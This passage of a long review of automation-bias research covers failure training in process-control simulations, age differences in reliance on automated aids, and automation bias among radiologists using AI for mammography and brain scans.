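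The score counts a complete check as correct however long it takes. In one of the experiments, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. If a complete check took 15 seconds, 19 checks would take nearly five minutes and prevent one wrong repair order that would have delayed the right repair by about a minute. Checking would then take more time than it saved. It is presumably still worthwhile when a crew's oxygen is at stake, and the experimenters had told everyone to check. But in some other plant, a low score alone wouldn't show over-reliance.

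### Practice with wrong diagnoses

In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some trainees to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during practice and told the others only that the aid could fail. Experiencing failures significantly reduced complacency, according to the abstract, which Hazel (2008) reprinted in a blog post, *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses opened more of the readings they needed, though the researchers cautioned that such training might not eliminate complacency completely.

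When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five participants (21%) followed it. These five had generally checked less than the others. Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any. If the two groups were equal in size, even a four-to-one split would occur by chance about a third of the time. So the experiment is evidence that meeting failures in training makes people check more, but only indirect evidence that it makes them catch more wrong diagnoses.

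The larger experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues supports the second step. Students who had seen one failure at the start of the working session were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. That failure didn't happen in training, but the experience was much the same.

The trainees who were only told about failures heard no figures, so a more informative warning might have narrowed the gap. There is little evidence of this elsewhere, though. Knocton and colleagues told half of their participants the aid's false-alarm rate, and those participants were not significantly better at finding mines.

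### Practice with misses

In a companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed trainees to misses instead (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for ignoring the procedure. All the students practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. They were all told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

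For about half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults. These students had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had done, so they could not overlook the misses. For the other students, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten faults correctly.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Students made an omission error if they did not react to a missed fault before the plant reached an extremely critical state. Bahner and colleagues report the errors as percentages, so the counts below are inferred from them.

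| | Met two misses in practice | Only told the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 2 of 11 (18%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

Practice with misses made students look around about a third more often while the aid was silent (η² of about 0.17), and they were far more likely to catch the first fault that the aid missed. The other group had caught up by the second missed fault, apparently having learned as much from one miss in the test as the first group had from two in practice. The training therefore made a visible difference only to the first miss, but in a plant where the aid misses a fault once in several years, that may be the only miss an operator ever faces.

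It is less clear that the extra checking caused the improvement. Students who caught the first fault the automation missed did not differ significantly in their checking from those who overlooked it, but a study of about 20 people could easily fail to detect a real link between checking and catching the fault. The training may also have changed which readings students opened or how closely they read them, and a count of clicks would not show either.

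### The lesson did not carry over

Experiencing misses had no detectable effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, students opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, with no significant difference between the groups. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, and the proportion was nearly the same in each group.

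The first nine faults are the cleaner test of the training, because by the fourteenth every student had worked through two misses, including those who had met none in practice. Even though the aid had failed on two of the previous four faults, 74% of the students still accepted its diagnosis of the fourteenth.

The effect of training didn't carry over in the other direction either. In a 2006 paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more while the aid was silent. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than that from the experiment with misses, which the researchers designed to test the point.

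Together the two results support Meyer's view that people can treat an aid's alarms and its silence separately. They contrast with an experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust of one function spread to others in the same system. Bahner and colleagues think people should doubt only the function that failed, not the whole machine. That is right if the functions fail for unrelated reasons. But if the alarm and the diagnosis depend on the same sensor, a miss is also a reason to doubt the next diagnosis, and the students would be wrong to doubt only the function that failed.

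Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell found a similar gap after a longer interval. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. The automation was fully reliable for some trainees, gave wrong diagnoses to others and missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone encountered both a wrong diagnosis and a miss in a three-hour test. Trainees who had practised with misses showed very strong automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong.

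Their practice may even have encouraged this. If an aid's only errors are misses, every diagnosis it gives is correct, so these trainees had spent hours learning that they could trust its diagnoses. That was a reasonable conclusion from their practice, but the test included a wrong diagnosis. Sanchez's participants learned about their aid in much the same way, and few of them caught the one error of the opposite type. Training with only one kind of failure could therefore make people worse at handling another, although the Berlin students who had experienced misses did no worse on the wrong diagnosis than the others.

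### Do people grow careless when nothing goes wrong?

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency can reinforce itself. As Reichenbach and colleagues describe it, correct advice from the aid raises the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. Because the advice was correct, skipping the check does no harm, and the saved effort is a small reward that encourages the operator to skip more next time. Other researchers have called a similar process "learned carelessness". A failure sets off the opposite process, which Reichenbach and colleagues expected to be stronger.

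If this is right, checking should decline over a long run of correct diagnoses. It did in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, and Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at what people stopped checking. In their experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 had no aid. The other three groups had aids that gave the same diagnoses but differed in how much of the repair they took over. In the middle three blocks, these aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one.

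The students with aids opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings over those three blocks, but they opened about 93.5% of the strictly necessary ones, with no decline. Manzey and colleagues describe this as learning to check efficiently, which seems fair.

Simple reinforcement also doesn't easily explain why the students dropped only the unnecessary readings. During the 18 correct diagnoses, skipping a necessary reading had no worse consequences than skipping an unnecessary one. If the students had skipped readings only because nothing bad followed, both kinds of checking should have declined. They must have been using what they knew about the plant to decide which readings to skip.

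Students checked slightly less when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group whose aid carried out the whole repair skipped the most, usually leaving out the steps that involved changing settings in the plant. They never had to make such changes during repairs, which may be why they were less willing to make them for a check.

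The other Berlin results give little support to the loop, which implies that people check less as their trust grows. In the experiment with misses, neither group's checking declined significantly over the nine correct diagnoses. Reichenbach and colleagues' students didn't check significantly less either, although their trust rose.

People who made commission errors also seem to have differed from the others before the aid failed. In the experiment with misses, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. The gap did not widen significantly as the faults went by, so it looks more like a difference in habits or skill than carelessness that grew during the session.

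Checking the readings did not always keep students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with three kinds of aid, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Before the wrong diagnosis, the students who would catch the error and those who would follow it spent about the same time per reading. Those who caught it then spent longer on each reading, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who followed the aid had stopped paying attention to what they opened. That fits the false recollections in their other experiment, but the timing alone is weak evidence, because people who notice that a reading contradicts the aid will naturally stop to look at it.

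None of this rules out the loop over longer periods. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the aid gave about ten diagnoses an hour. If an aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses and an operator skips one check in five, a skipped check will let an error through once in 500 diagnoses on average, or about once in 50 hours. An operator could become very careless in that time without any penalty. A session of two or three hours is too short to show this, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years.

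The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies too much for a general estimate. It was 20% among Reichenbach and colleagues' students who had experienced no earlier failure, 43% in the experiment with three kinds of aid and 74% in the experiment with misses, although all three used versions of the same simulated plant. Differences in the fault and the amount of practice probably explain much of the variation. Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only people who had passed a 45-minute test of their skills.

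### Telling people whether they were right

The loop depends on people not finding out when skipping a check led to a wrong decision. Outcome feedback, which tells people after each decision whether it was correct, should therefore interrupt it.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested such feedback with 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students judged from the length of bars whether products were faulty, and earned or lost points for each decision. One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that a student working alone should be right about 80% of the time. Everyone practised on 80 items with the aid and learned after each one whether they had been right. Only half the students continued to get this feedback in the 200 items that followed.

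Without feedback during the work, students relied too little on the better aid. Feedback increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, and made them better at telling faulty products from sound ones. Both groups had already received feedback on eighty practice items, which was not enough, so the benefit came from continuing the feedback during the work.

Feedback did not reduce the use of the poorer aid, which Wiczorek and Meyer call misuse. They had expected people to work alone when the aid was worse than they were. But some of that use was probably sensible, because even a 70% aid is useful if it errs on different items from the student. Its signal multiplies the odds of a fault by 2.3, so a student who can't decide about an item should follow it.

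Feedback doesn't always help people adjust their trust to changes in an aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, participants received immediate feedback while the aid's reliability changed from block to block. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust declined in both groups, whether reliability was rising or falling.

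One possible reason is that the feedback was about the final answer. Someone who is told "wrong" after overruling a correct aid has evidence in the aid's favor, but may remember only the failure. Training may work better if it reports separately whether the aid was right and whether the person was right. The Berlin trainees who experienced misses had similar feedback, because they could compare the faults they had written down with the ones the aid had announced.

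Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. An operator who orders the wrong repair usually finds out because the fault persists, but one who dismisses a true warning about slow wear in a pump may have changed jobs by the time the pump breaks, and so never learn of the mistake.

### How long does the training last, and what does it cover?

The researchers measured most of these effects soon after practice. Bahner and colleagues tested their trainees in the same session as the practice. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, one early failure kept checking high through about two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. Sauer and colleagues waited a week between practice and test, the longest interval among these studies, and their clearest result concerns a failure the trainees had not practised.

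In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was either 100% or 50% reliable, then completed a two-and-a-half-hour test with automation that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The training had little effect on their performance or complacency. Low reliability during the test made them perform worse and feel less confident, while high reliability was accompanied by complacency regardless of training. So automation's reliability on the job may soon affect people more than its reliability in training.

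How soon the effect of a failure wears off might depend more on the number of uses than on the time passed. Under the delta rule with a rate of 0.05, which roughly matched the recovery of trust in Berlin, 100 correct diagnoses would erase more than 99% of the effect of one failure. An operator who sees ten diagnoses an hour would reach that point in little more than a day's work, while one who sees a diagnosis a week would take about two years. But the rule describes trust, and the Berlin students kept checking after their trust had largely recovered. None of these experiments followed trained operators through months of work without an automation failure, so they can't show how often operators need refresher courses.

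Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the students who checked the aid more did worse at their other tasks, so their results can't show whether the training produced appropriate reliance or some under-reliance. During practice, the aid missed two faults in ten. If the real aid misses two in 1,000, trainees who take the practice rate as typical will check it far more than they need to.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that, for failures trainers can foresee, trainees practise with errors in every function of the aid. The evidence supports this, but none of these experiments compared trainees who met both misses and wrong diagnoses in practice with trainees who met only one kind. Those who met both might learn a separate lesson about each kind of error, or they might learn to doubt the aid more generally.

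The difference would matter because nobody can rehearse a failure that nobody has thought of. Researchers could test this by training people on both kinds of error and later giving them a new one, such as a correct diagnosis paired with the wrong repair, or readings that have frozen at their normal values. None of these studies did so. Frozen readings would be an especially hard test, because an operator who checked everything would find that it all agreed with the aid.

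## Older and younger users: willingness, workload and speed of adjustment

Most participants in the training experiments were students, but many users of automation at home, on the road and on farms are much older. In the combine simulator, adults of around 70 trusted the aid more than students did, yet they checked more of its alarms. In other studies, older adults have depended on an aid more than younger ones, less, or about equally. Pak (2015), in *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance*, a report to the US Air Force, also notes that some studies found over-trust among older users and others found under-trust.

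### Trucks, packages and a loading alarm

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) of the Georgia Institute of Technology made the most detailed comparison, in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*. They had 60 students and 60 adults with an average age of 71 run a simulated warehouse. Participants matched the barcode-like tags on incoming packages to a list while trucks filled up out of sight. An aid announced when a truck was full. Participants could also hold down a key to look into the truck, but this hid the packages. They earned 100 points for sending off a full truck and lost 200 for sending one too early or letting it overload.

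The aid made only false alarms for half of each age group and only misses for the other half. Its accuracy was 90% for the first 120 trucks, then dropped without notice to 60% for the last 40. The table shows how often people went along with the aid without looking.

| | Younger, false alarms | Older, false alarms | Younger, misses | Older, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms accepted, trucks 1–40 | 47% | 63% | 68% | 87% |
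| Alarms accepted, trucks 41–80 | 39% | 56% | 70% | 89% |
| Alarms accepted, trucks 81–120 | 35% | 50% | 72% | 89% |
| Alarms accepted, trucks 121–160 | 34% | 55% | 79% | 93% |
| Silences accepted, trucks 1–40 | 32% | 64% | 31% | 79% |

(Mayer and colleagues do not give the older adults' averages for silences. The two in the table follow from their overall dependence scores, which for the students are the average of the other two measures.)

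The older adults accepted more of everything. Mayer and colleagues analysed the age groups separately, so they did not test this difference, but the averages and spreads they report suggest that the gap in alarms is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the older adults adjusted to false alarms about as quickly as the students. Between the first 40 trucks and the third 40, the share of alarms the older adults accepted fell by 13 percentage points, from a higher starting level, while the students' share fell by 12. In the combine experiment, by contrast, many older adults were still checking reliable alarms after an hour.

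Neither age group reacted much when the aid got worse. When it gave false alarms for four trucks in ten, the students accepted about as many alarms as before, and the older adults accepted slightly more.

We can partly judge from the points whether the older adults relied on the aid too much. Sending a truck too early lost 200 points instead of gaining 100, a difference of 300, so when the aid was wrong about one truck in ten, checking after an alarm saved 30 points on average. At worst, checking made someone run out of time on a package, which turned a gain into an equal loss. The difference was 30 points for an older adult and 20 for a student, because the experimenters gave older adults more points per package to make up for their slower pace. Most checks would have lost fewer points than this, so checking was usually worthwhile, but an older adult who found it hard to switch between the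 tasks had some excuse for not doing it. In the last block, checking saved 120 points on average, so accepting half the alarms unchecked was plainly over-reliance.

It is harder to judge how people treated the aid's silences. A truck took 12 to 22 seconds to fill and could then wait for 10 more, so anyone who had learned the timing could catch every miss by looking only when an alarm was overdue. That person would have accepted the aid's silence for nine trucks in ten. The 79% for the older adults whose aid missed full trucks doesn't show by itself whether they used this sensible strategy or didn't bother to look.

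### What people heard about the aid beforehand

Before the session, each participant heard the aid described in one of three ways: as a proven, error-free product from an established company, as an untested prototype that would make some errors, or as a very reliable aid that could make errors. The third description included an explanation of misses and false alarms.

For the first 40 trucks, students who had heard the aid described as a proven product depended on it 58% of the time, compared with 41% of the time for those told it was a prototype and 35% for those given an explanation of its errors. By the next 40 trucks, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The older adults' averages, in the same order, work out at about 82%, 77% and 61%. The company's reputation hardly affected them, but those who had heard the two kinds of error explained depended on the aid considerably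 less.

Pak's report describes another study in which older adults also paid less attention to appearances. People rated their trust in a diabetes app with an on-screen adviser. When the app was unreliable, younger adults tended to trust it more if the adviser looked old. The adviser's apparent age did not significantly affect older adults' trust.

The effect of explaining the errors may account for part of the conflict with the combine experiment. Everyone in the combine experiment encountered a miss and a false alarm during practice. In the warehouse experiment, the aid worked perfectly during practice, and two-thirds of participants were not told what kinds of error it could make. Older adults may depend heavily on an aid until they are shown how it fails, and then become more careful than students. The evidence is thin because there were only 20 older adults per description and they varied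 widely. For acceptance of alarms alone, the difference between descriptions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The idea would be easy to test by giving half of the older participants a false alarm during practice.

### More work, costlier mistakes and worse aids

In McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), younger and older adults did two tasks at once, at one of three levels of workload, with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Both age groups accepted the aid's silences more readily than its alarms. As the workload rose, younger adults complied with more alarms, including false ones. Older adults complied with alarms and relied on silences at fairly high rates regardless of workload, although a higher workload made their performance worse.

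By contrast, an earlier experiment from the same university found that older adults depended on an automated aid less than younger ones did. In that experiment, which Mayer and colleagues recount from Johnson's thesis, people monitored engine gauges and a radar screen in a flight simulation, with an aid for the gauges that was right 80% of the time. Whether the aid gave mostly false alarms, mostly misses or an even mix made no significant difference to how much either age group depended on it.

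In a 2004 experiment, Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers compared aids that were 100%, 80% and 60% reliable and found no age difference in reliance. Sanchez, Calcaterra and Tran report in *Automation in the Home* that the older adults in that experiment were better at noticing drops in reliability. This seems to conflict with the warehouse results, in which older adults' acceptance of alarms barely changed when reliability fell from 90% to 60%. But people can notice that an aid has become less reliable without checking it more, particularly if checking means leaving another task.

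Ezer, Fisk and Rogers varied the penalty for errors. Sixteen older and 16 younger adults did a counting task with an imperfect aid, and could either accept its answer or count for themselves. Both age groups relied on the aid less when the penalty was larger, and both tended to rely on it too little. The older adults changed their behaviour less as the penalty changed. They may have had more trouble keeping track of the penalty, which kept shifting during the task.

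The clearest case of under-reliance comes from airport security. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann, Wickens and Kramer (2003) had 45 younger and 45 older adults search X-ray images of luggage, some with an aid and some without. The aid had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0. The aid improved only the younger adults' sensitivity, although both age groups judged it about equally reliable.

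McCarley and colleagues suggest that the older adults used the aid's advice too little. That is probably right if their own sensitivity was well below 2.0, because they could then have improved by always following the aid. If they could already do about as well as the aid, it could help them less. They also varied in how they used its cues, so even though they did not improve on average, some people may have ignored the aid while others followed it too often.

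### Trust in cars, banks and pacemakers

All of these studies used tasks the experimenters had invented. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) asked about more familiar devices. In an online survey, 59 students, 53 West Point cadets and 36 older adults read 16 short stories, such as one about a man with a weather radio, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust the technology.

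| Average trust rating | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Transportation | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Reliable devices | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Unreliable devices | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Older adults trusted transport automation much more than the students did, but they trusted banking and health automation no more than the students did. Any general claim that older people trust automation more or less would therefore depend on which devices the experimenter chose.

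The bottom two rows are more surprising. Students trusted reliable devices far more than unreliable ones, while older adults made almost no distinction, even though the stories described how each device had performed. However, each story was about a different device, so comparing reliable with unreliable devices also meant comparing, for instance, a blood glucose meter with a blood pressure cuff. The article is also inconsistent about which devices were reliable. In the text, the pacemaker is reliable and the weather radio is unreliable, but the list of scenarios reverses them. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

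Broader attitudes do not match behaviour very well either. According to the literature summarised in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, older adults over-depend on automation in experiments, but in opinion surveys they are more negative than younger people about self-driving cars.

### Is it a shortage of attention?

The usual explanation for over-reliance among older adults is that doing two tasks at once leaves them too little attention to check the aid. Declining working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, could also make it harder to remember how often the aid has been wrong. This fits the warehouse results well. The older adults there relied heavily on the aid even though they had 10.5 seconds per package and the students only 7, so the extra time may not have been enough to make the work equally hard. It also fits early observations from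 the cooking study by Sanchez, Calcaterra and Tran, where a screen tracked the ingredients people had added. Even the older adults who relied on this screen used it little when there were no distractions.

But in McBride and colleagues' experiment, only the younger adults accepted more alarms as the workload rose. If a shortage of attention makes people accept alarms, the older adults should have done so too. They may have been stretched even at the lowest workload, so that more work could not change much, but this explanation is less convincing because the flight simulation, which also had two tasks, showed the opposite pattern.

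A shortage of attention during the task can't explain the survey results, because people could take as long as they liked over each story. The cadets, who were about 19, ignored reliability just as the older adults did, so that pattern can occur without poor working memory. In another experiment, older adults with better working memory did better than the others when the aid was right, but just as badly when it was wrong.

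### Are older people more cautious?

Caution would explain why the older adults in the combine kept checking alarms that were nearly always true. It might also explain older adults' low trust in health devices, where failures can be very serious. But their trust was highest for cars, where failures can be just as serious. Pak and colleagues cite a suggestion that older drivers welcome any safety automation, however imperfect, because it helps them keep driving and stay independent. A cautious person in that situation might well prefer to have the device.

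Ezer and colleagues' results fit this explanation poorly. If older adults were especially worried about errors, they should have reacted strongly when the penalty for errors increased, but they reacted less than younger adults. In the warehouse task, older adults also accepted more alarms without looking than the students did, even though a wrong dispatch lost 200 points.

Caution doesn't explain the luggage result very well either. A cautious screener would report a weapon on weaker evidence and so stop more bags. But caution alone wouldn't prevent the screener from using a helpful cue to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, and that ability failed to improve.

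### Do they dislike new technology?

This explanation fits the evidence least well. It is consistent with the opinion surveys about self-driving cars. It could also account for the older adults' neglect of the luggage aid, except that they rated the aid's reliability no lower than the younger adults did. It can't explain why older adults depended so much on the warehouse aid.

In the cooking study, some older adults went to considerable trouble to work around a poor device. The screen lagged about 15 seconds behind their hands, so they added half of one ingredient and started on another while it caught up. Participants did not know that the "automation" was a person in another room counting their hand movements on video. Younger adults mostly used the screen to confirm that they had followed the recipe. Sanchez, Calcaterra and Tran were still collecting data and give no counts, but the workaround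 suggests that these older adults were willing to use the device.

However, the experiments may understate dislike of technology, because people who strongly dislike it rarely volunteer for studies of automated aids. The survey by Pak and colleagues was online, so it would have excluded anyone who avoided computers.

### Who the older participants were

Both age groups in the warehouse had to pass an eyesight test, and the older adults in the survey all lived independently, so the older participants were probably healthier and more capable than many people their age. Most of the studies also compared people of about 20 with people of about 70 and left out the ages in between, when most people supervise automation at work. If reliance changes with age, these experiments can't show whether it changes gradually from 30 or abruptly after retirement.

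Older and younger participants also differed in experience. A 70-year-old may have spent 40 years working with machines that broke down in particular ways, while a first-year student has no such history. Recruiting people with equal experience of the same job, some of whom had started it at 25 and others at 50, would have been a fairer test, but none of these studies did this.

The sessions were also short. The warehouse session lasted about 80 minutes. People came to the cooking study on five different days, but nobody followed older adults through months of using the same aid. Most of the aids gave an alarm or a brief verdict, so the findings may not carry over to an AI assistant that gives its advice in several fluent paragraphs.

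Participants aged about 70 in the 2009 warehouse study were born in the late 1930s, and many had finished most of their working lives before smartphones became common. Someone who turned 70 in 2026 was about 25 when the first IBM personal computer went on sale. Any part of the age difference that came from unfamiliarity with computers has probably shrunk since the study, but any effect of slower task switching probably hasn't.

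## Reading mammograms with AI: omission, commission and years of practice

Radiologists who read screening mammograms all do much the same job, but some have done it for two years and others for fifteen. Comparing them is therefore a better test of the effect of experience than comparing students with retired adults. They examine breast X-rays of women, most of whom have no symptoms, and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. An automated aid may mark suspicious areas, give the examination a suspicion score or suggest a rating, but the radiologist makes the decision.

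Radiologists can make the same two errors as the pilots. They make an omission error when they miss a cancer that the aid did not mark, and a commission error when they recall a healthy woman because the aid marked her mammogram.

### Five cancers in a thousand examinations

Ordinary screening in southwest Sweden finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. When cancer is that rare, even a very good aid will mostly mark healthy tissue. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported how many cancers radiologists found at each level of an AI suspicion score.

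| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| Top of score 10 ("extra high risk") | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

The software drew marks only on examinations with scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists found cancer in 238 of those 9,226 women, so about 97% of the women whose images could carry a mark had no cancer that screening found. A low score, on the other hand, was almost always right. (The table leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed, so low scores look a little safer than they were.)

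People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a computer aid. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one.

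Wanting more evidence when cancer is rare is partly sensible. At five cancers per 1,000 women, the odds are 199 to 1 against cancer before the radiologist looks at the images. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, the best threshold, β, is about 2. If half the women had cancer, it would be 0.01. An experiment that saves time by showing cancer in half its images therefore tests readers who should use a very different threshold from the one they use at work.

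### A box in the wrong place

Clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, long before the current AI systems. Early studies concluded that on average it helped a little or made no difference. In a British case study, Alberdi and colleagues found that this average hid opposite effects. The software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others, even though readers could report that they mistrusted it.

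One of their explanations is that readers demanded stronger evidence for a recall when no prompt appeared. A radiologist who would normally recall a woman with a moderately suspicious shadow might wait for the prompts, see none and decide not to recall her. The rules said that a reader who had decided on a recall must not drop it for lack of a prompt, but a reader who put off the decision until after seeing the prompts could count the lack of one against a recall without breaking the rules.

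Kunar and colleagues later studied the effect with students, because few radiologists have time to read thousands of images for an experiment. A mark on the cancer helped the students find it. They missed many more cancers when the mark was somewhere else or when there was no mark.

In 2022, Kunar tested whether it matters when people see the marks. Each of the two experiments had 20 students, about 19 years old on average, whose only training in mammography was a short lesson. They saw 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. The aid drew a red box around the cancer in 60 of those, boxed the wrong place in 20 and drew nothing in the other 20. It also drew a box in 225 of the 900 normal images. Only one box in five contained a cancer, and 97% of the images without a box were normal.

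In the first experiment, students who saw the boxes from the start missed 26% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of normal images. When they answered on their own first and could then choose whether to see the box, they missed 32% and raised false alarms on 17%. They asked to see the box for only about a third of the images.

In the second experiment, students always saw the box, either at once or after giving their own answer. They missed 29% of the cancers when it appeared at once and 21% when it appeared afterwards, with no significant difference in false alarms. Kunar also reports a larger gap, 21% against 32%, between the students who always saw the box afterwards and those in the first experiment who could choose.

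### Should the reader look first?

Kunar recommends that all clinics show the marks only after the reader's own search, but the evidence does not fully support this. When the mark was in the right place, students who saw it after their own search missed 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw it at once. Kunar suggests that people who had just answered "no cancer" were reluctant to change their minds.

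The better order therefore depends on how good the aid is. Assuming the students' habits stayed the same, Kunar's averages imply that they would miss fewer cancers with the box shown at once if the aid correctly boxed more than about 75% to 85% of cancers. In the experiment it boxed 60%. The exact threshold depends on how Kunar weighted the three kinds of cancer image.

The benefit of looking first came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place. Students answered only "present" or "absent", so a student who believed a misplaced box would have scored a correct answer without finding the cancer. Kunar acknowledges this problem. It probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because if students had trusted late boxes more, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal images with boxes, and they did not.

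The students also answered quickly, taking about 1.3 seconds on average for their first answer and about half a second for their second. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or more than a minute each. Readers who know that marks are coming may also search less carefully beforehand. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did with no aid.

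Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the aid's drawbacks made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance.

### Ratings that were wrong on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The average years of experience in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

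| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Bias towards AI ratings that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but they still got more than half wrong. Experience also made radiologists less likely to commit commission errors by following a rating that was too high, which leads to needless tests. This doesn't mean that experience protects equally well against a rating that is too low, which could leave a cancer untreated.

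All the radiologists had AI suggestions throughout, so the gap between the two accuracy columns reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The less experienced readers accepted most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected some of the right ones, so they were not simply copying the AI. If the accuracy figures apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly and the moderately experienced group about 64%, while copying every suggestion would have given 70%.

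*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also had some reason to trust the AI's later suggestions after seeing ten correct ones in a row.

A small study of brain scans found a similar benefit of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans in which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. With about three readers at each level, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

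### Which errors do radiologists catch?

Radiologists can be very good at rejecting false alarms. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services that look for bleeding in the brain with radiologists who could see the AI's results. The AI raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds, while the radiologists raised 4 and missed 12. They must therefore have rejected at least 289 of the AI's false alarms (99%) and caught at least 33 of its misses (73%). Readers know where to check when the AI raises an alarm, but not when it misses a bleed. However, the bleeds that the AI missed may have been harder for anyone to see, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reliance.

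False alarms on mammograms are harder to dismiss when they look like cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist corrected 63% of the AI's errors on large, benign specks of calcium, 46% on tiny ones and 21% on benign masses. The study's counts of these findings are slightly inconsistent, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

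Radiologists' own reports of trust are again a poor guide to how much they rely on AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression. Dratsch and colleagues studied different radiologists and a different tool, but their participants followed wrong ratings too often for such answers to be taken at face value.

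### The Swedish trial

The best evidence shows that AI improves screening, even though it can mislead very experienced radiologists. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard European method, in which two radiologists read every examination.

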